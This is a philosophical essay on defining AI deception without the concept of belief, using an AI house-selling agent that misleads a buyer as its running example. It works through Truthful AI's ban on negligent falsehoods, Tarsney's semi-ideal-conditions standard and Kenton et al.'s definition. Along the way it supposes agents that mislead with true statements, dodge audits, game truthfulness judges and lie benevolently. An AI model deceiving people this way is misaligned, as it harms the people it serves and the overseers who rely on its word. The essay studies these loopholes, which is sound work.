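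People also have interests other than money. Fehige and Wessels, in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, argue that people often want not to have false beliefs, whatever the consequences. If getting what we want is part of our welfare, a false belief can be part of the harm as well as a cause of it. This explains why deceiving someone might wrong them even if they die happy without discovering the deception. It also makes the account depend on belief twice, since the desire is itself about beliefs. If there were no beliefs, the desire to have no false ones would automatically be satisfied.

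### Can neuroscience say what went wrong?

Churchland denies that eliminativism would mean "the end of our normative concerns", and expects neuroscience to provide better terms for them. He argues that the laws of folk psychology only describe how people think. They seem to set standards because we value most of the patterns they describe, but we don't value all of them, such as the pattern that people who want something with all their heart are usually shattered to learn that they can't have it. He thinks a mature neuroscience would describe many more ways of thinking, and that people would then decide which to encourage, perhaps the more efficient or reliable ones.

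These are standards for how well a brain works, and Churchland doesn't explain how they lead to rules about how people may treat each other. The buyer's brain worked well by such standards, so the problem probably lies in the relation between the brain and the house.

One possible rule would forbid messages that later lead to large prediction errors. It would forbid the remark about the driveway, because on moving day the buyer sees a fence where their brain predicted a garage door. But it would also forbid jokes and detective stories, and it would permit any deception that nobody discovered. An agent could obey it by selling only to investors who would never visit.

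To prevent this, the rule could count the errors that *would* occur if the buyer went and looked. Applying it would then mean comparing the buyer's brain state with the house itself, which is close to asking whether that state is accurate. Churchland might accept this, because the state need not resemble a sentence or obey the laws of folk psychology. If so, we could restate an important part of the ban in neuroscientific terms.

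We could also try to describe the problem in terms of behaviour. Suppose buyers can sign and then cancel after visiting the house. Among those who sign after reading the remark about the driveway, half cancel if there is no garage, but only a tenth if there is one. Among those who sign after reading "there is no garage", few cancel in either case. The difference shows which message left buyers unprepared for the house as it is. But it doesn't explain why the agent shouldn't leave them unprepared. The natural explanation is that they didn't know what they were agreeing to, which brings back Korsgaard's account and the folk psychology it relies on.

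### Forbidding false statements

Another approach is to judge only what an AI system says. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that current systems should have been able to recognise as "unacceptably likely to be false". This rule would forbid the agent to say "there is a garage", whether it was trying to mislead the buyer or had failed to check the floor plan. In *Learning About Deception From Lawyers* (2019), Shiffrin notes that several areas of human law already regulate negligent deception, and thinks philosophers should pay more attention to it.

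Evans and colleagues suggest that such a strict rule may suit AI systems better than people. AI systems might be able to meet higher standards consistently, protecting their right to lie may matter less, and checking what they say could take far fewer resources.

The rule wrongly permits the remark about the driveway, because the remark was true. The proposed remedy is *truthfulness amplification*, in which users ask further questions that the system must answer truthfully, such as whether an impartial auditor would call its last statement misleading. The house buyer could ask, "Would I be less likely to sign if I saw the floor plan?" The agent would have to say yes, and it could work out that answer without using the concept of belief.

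Tarsney finds this useful but insufficient. People often can't question an advertisement, and a capable system might discourage questions or find true but misleading answers. Unwary people may also fail to ask. The house buyer, for example, has little reason to ask more about parking because the buyer thinks that question is already settled.

The rule still relies partly on mental notions. Whether a sentence is false depends on what it means, which depends on how people understand it. If "wide driveway" became local slang for a garage, the agent's remark would be false. Enforcement also depends on what the inspectors believe. As *truthfulness standards and credibility* points out, a standard that aims at truth in practice rewards whatever its judges find credible, so the most efficient way to meet it may be to sound convincing.

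### What the buyer would endorse

Tarsney proposes a broader standard, which compares people's beliefs and choices with those they would endorse under *semi-ideal conditions*. Someone is in these conditions if they

1. have been presented with all the publicly available information that is relevant; and
2. have had enough time to think about it.

Tarsney doesn't assume that they reason well or draw the right conclusions. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move someone's beliefs about a question further from those they would endorse under these conditions. It is manipulative if it tends to move someone's choice further from the one they would endorse under the same conditions. The definition of manipulation doesn't mention beliefs, so it is more promising for an eliminativist.

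That definition forbids the remark about the driveway, because the buyer would have regarded signing as a mistake if they had seen the floor plan and thought it over. To "endorse" something is to approve of it for the person's actual situation, even if the informed person would act differently. For example, a fully informed buyer wouldn't need a survey of the house, but would still endorse an uninformed buyer's decision to get one.

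Tarsney argues against using the truth, or what is actually good for someone, as the standard for deception, because such objective standards would permit AI systems to deceive people for their own good, and might even require it. A system could conceal evidence about the side effects of vaccines so that people reached the justified conclusion that vaccines are generally safe, or exaggerate the short-term health benefits of exercise. Distinguishing benevolent from malicious deception would require controversial judgements about what is rational or good, so in practice AI systems would promote the views of their developers or regulators.

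This argument works best against standards based only on the overall result. A rule against making people less accurate on any particular question would already forbid the system from exaggerating the benefits of exercise, even if the exaggeration made people healthier. But somebody would still have to decide what is true, which is easy for questions about garages and much harder for many political questions.

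Tarsney's standard has its own weakness, because it uses only *publicly* available information. Suppose only the owner and the agent know that the basement flooded last winter, and the agent tells the buyer that it has never flooded. A buyer who had read every public record would have found no mention of a flood and might still endorse signing, so Tarsney's definitions could permit an outright lie. Adding whatever the agent has on record to the public information would solve this problem.

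The standard still relies on deliberation and endorsement. We could observe what informed people say about a choice, but we would have to treat their words as a judgement about it. Tarsney estimates that directly testing even one model against the standard would take thousands of hours of human work, and therefore suggests training other AI systems to detect misleading statements and add missing information.

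### Making actions fit the world worse

The last option is to forbid messages that lead people to act in ways that suit their circumstances less well. Tarsney discusses a related definition of deception by Kenton and colleagues (2021), on which a receiver "registers" a signal and responds in a way that benefits the signaller. The response would be appropriate if the signal meant that some condition held, but the condition doesn't hold. This definition doesn't ascribe beliefs to either party. The buyer's signature fits it well, since signing would be appropriate if there were a garage.

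A rule based only on how well actions turn out gives stranger results. Suppose a house would suit a buyer better than any other, even without a garage. An honest agent says there is no garage, and the buyer panics and buys a worse house. The rule would forbid the agent's honest statement but permit the agent to say there was a garage. The rule also needs a standard for when an action suits someone, and the usual standard is what that person wants.

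The table compares this rule with the ban on negligent falsehoods and with Tarsney's standard for choices.

| What the agent does | No negligent falsehoods | Tarsney's standard for choices | No worse-fitting actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the driveway, and the buyer overpays | Permits | Forbids | Forbids |
| Denies a flood that no public record mentions, and the buyer overpays | Forbids | Permits | Forbids |
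| Says that there is a garage, and the buyer takes the house that suits them best | Forbids | Permits | Permits |
| Says that there is no garage, and the buyer panics and takes a worse house | Permits | Forbids | Forbids |

An engineer could forbid all three deceptive messages by combining the ban on false statements with either of the other two bans. The combined rule would also forbid the honest message unless it made an exception for plain answers to the buyer's questions.

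The helpful lie about the garage is the hardest case for an eliminativist. Tarsney's full definition forbids the lie because it moves the buyer's beliefs about the garage away from what the buyer would endorse. Without the part about beliefs, only the ban on false statements forbids it, and the agent could avoid that ban by mentioning the driveway instead. The buyer would then get the best house because of a mistake the agent had deliberately caused, and none of the three rules would forbid this.
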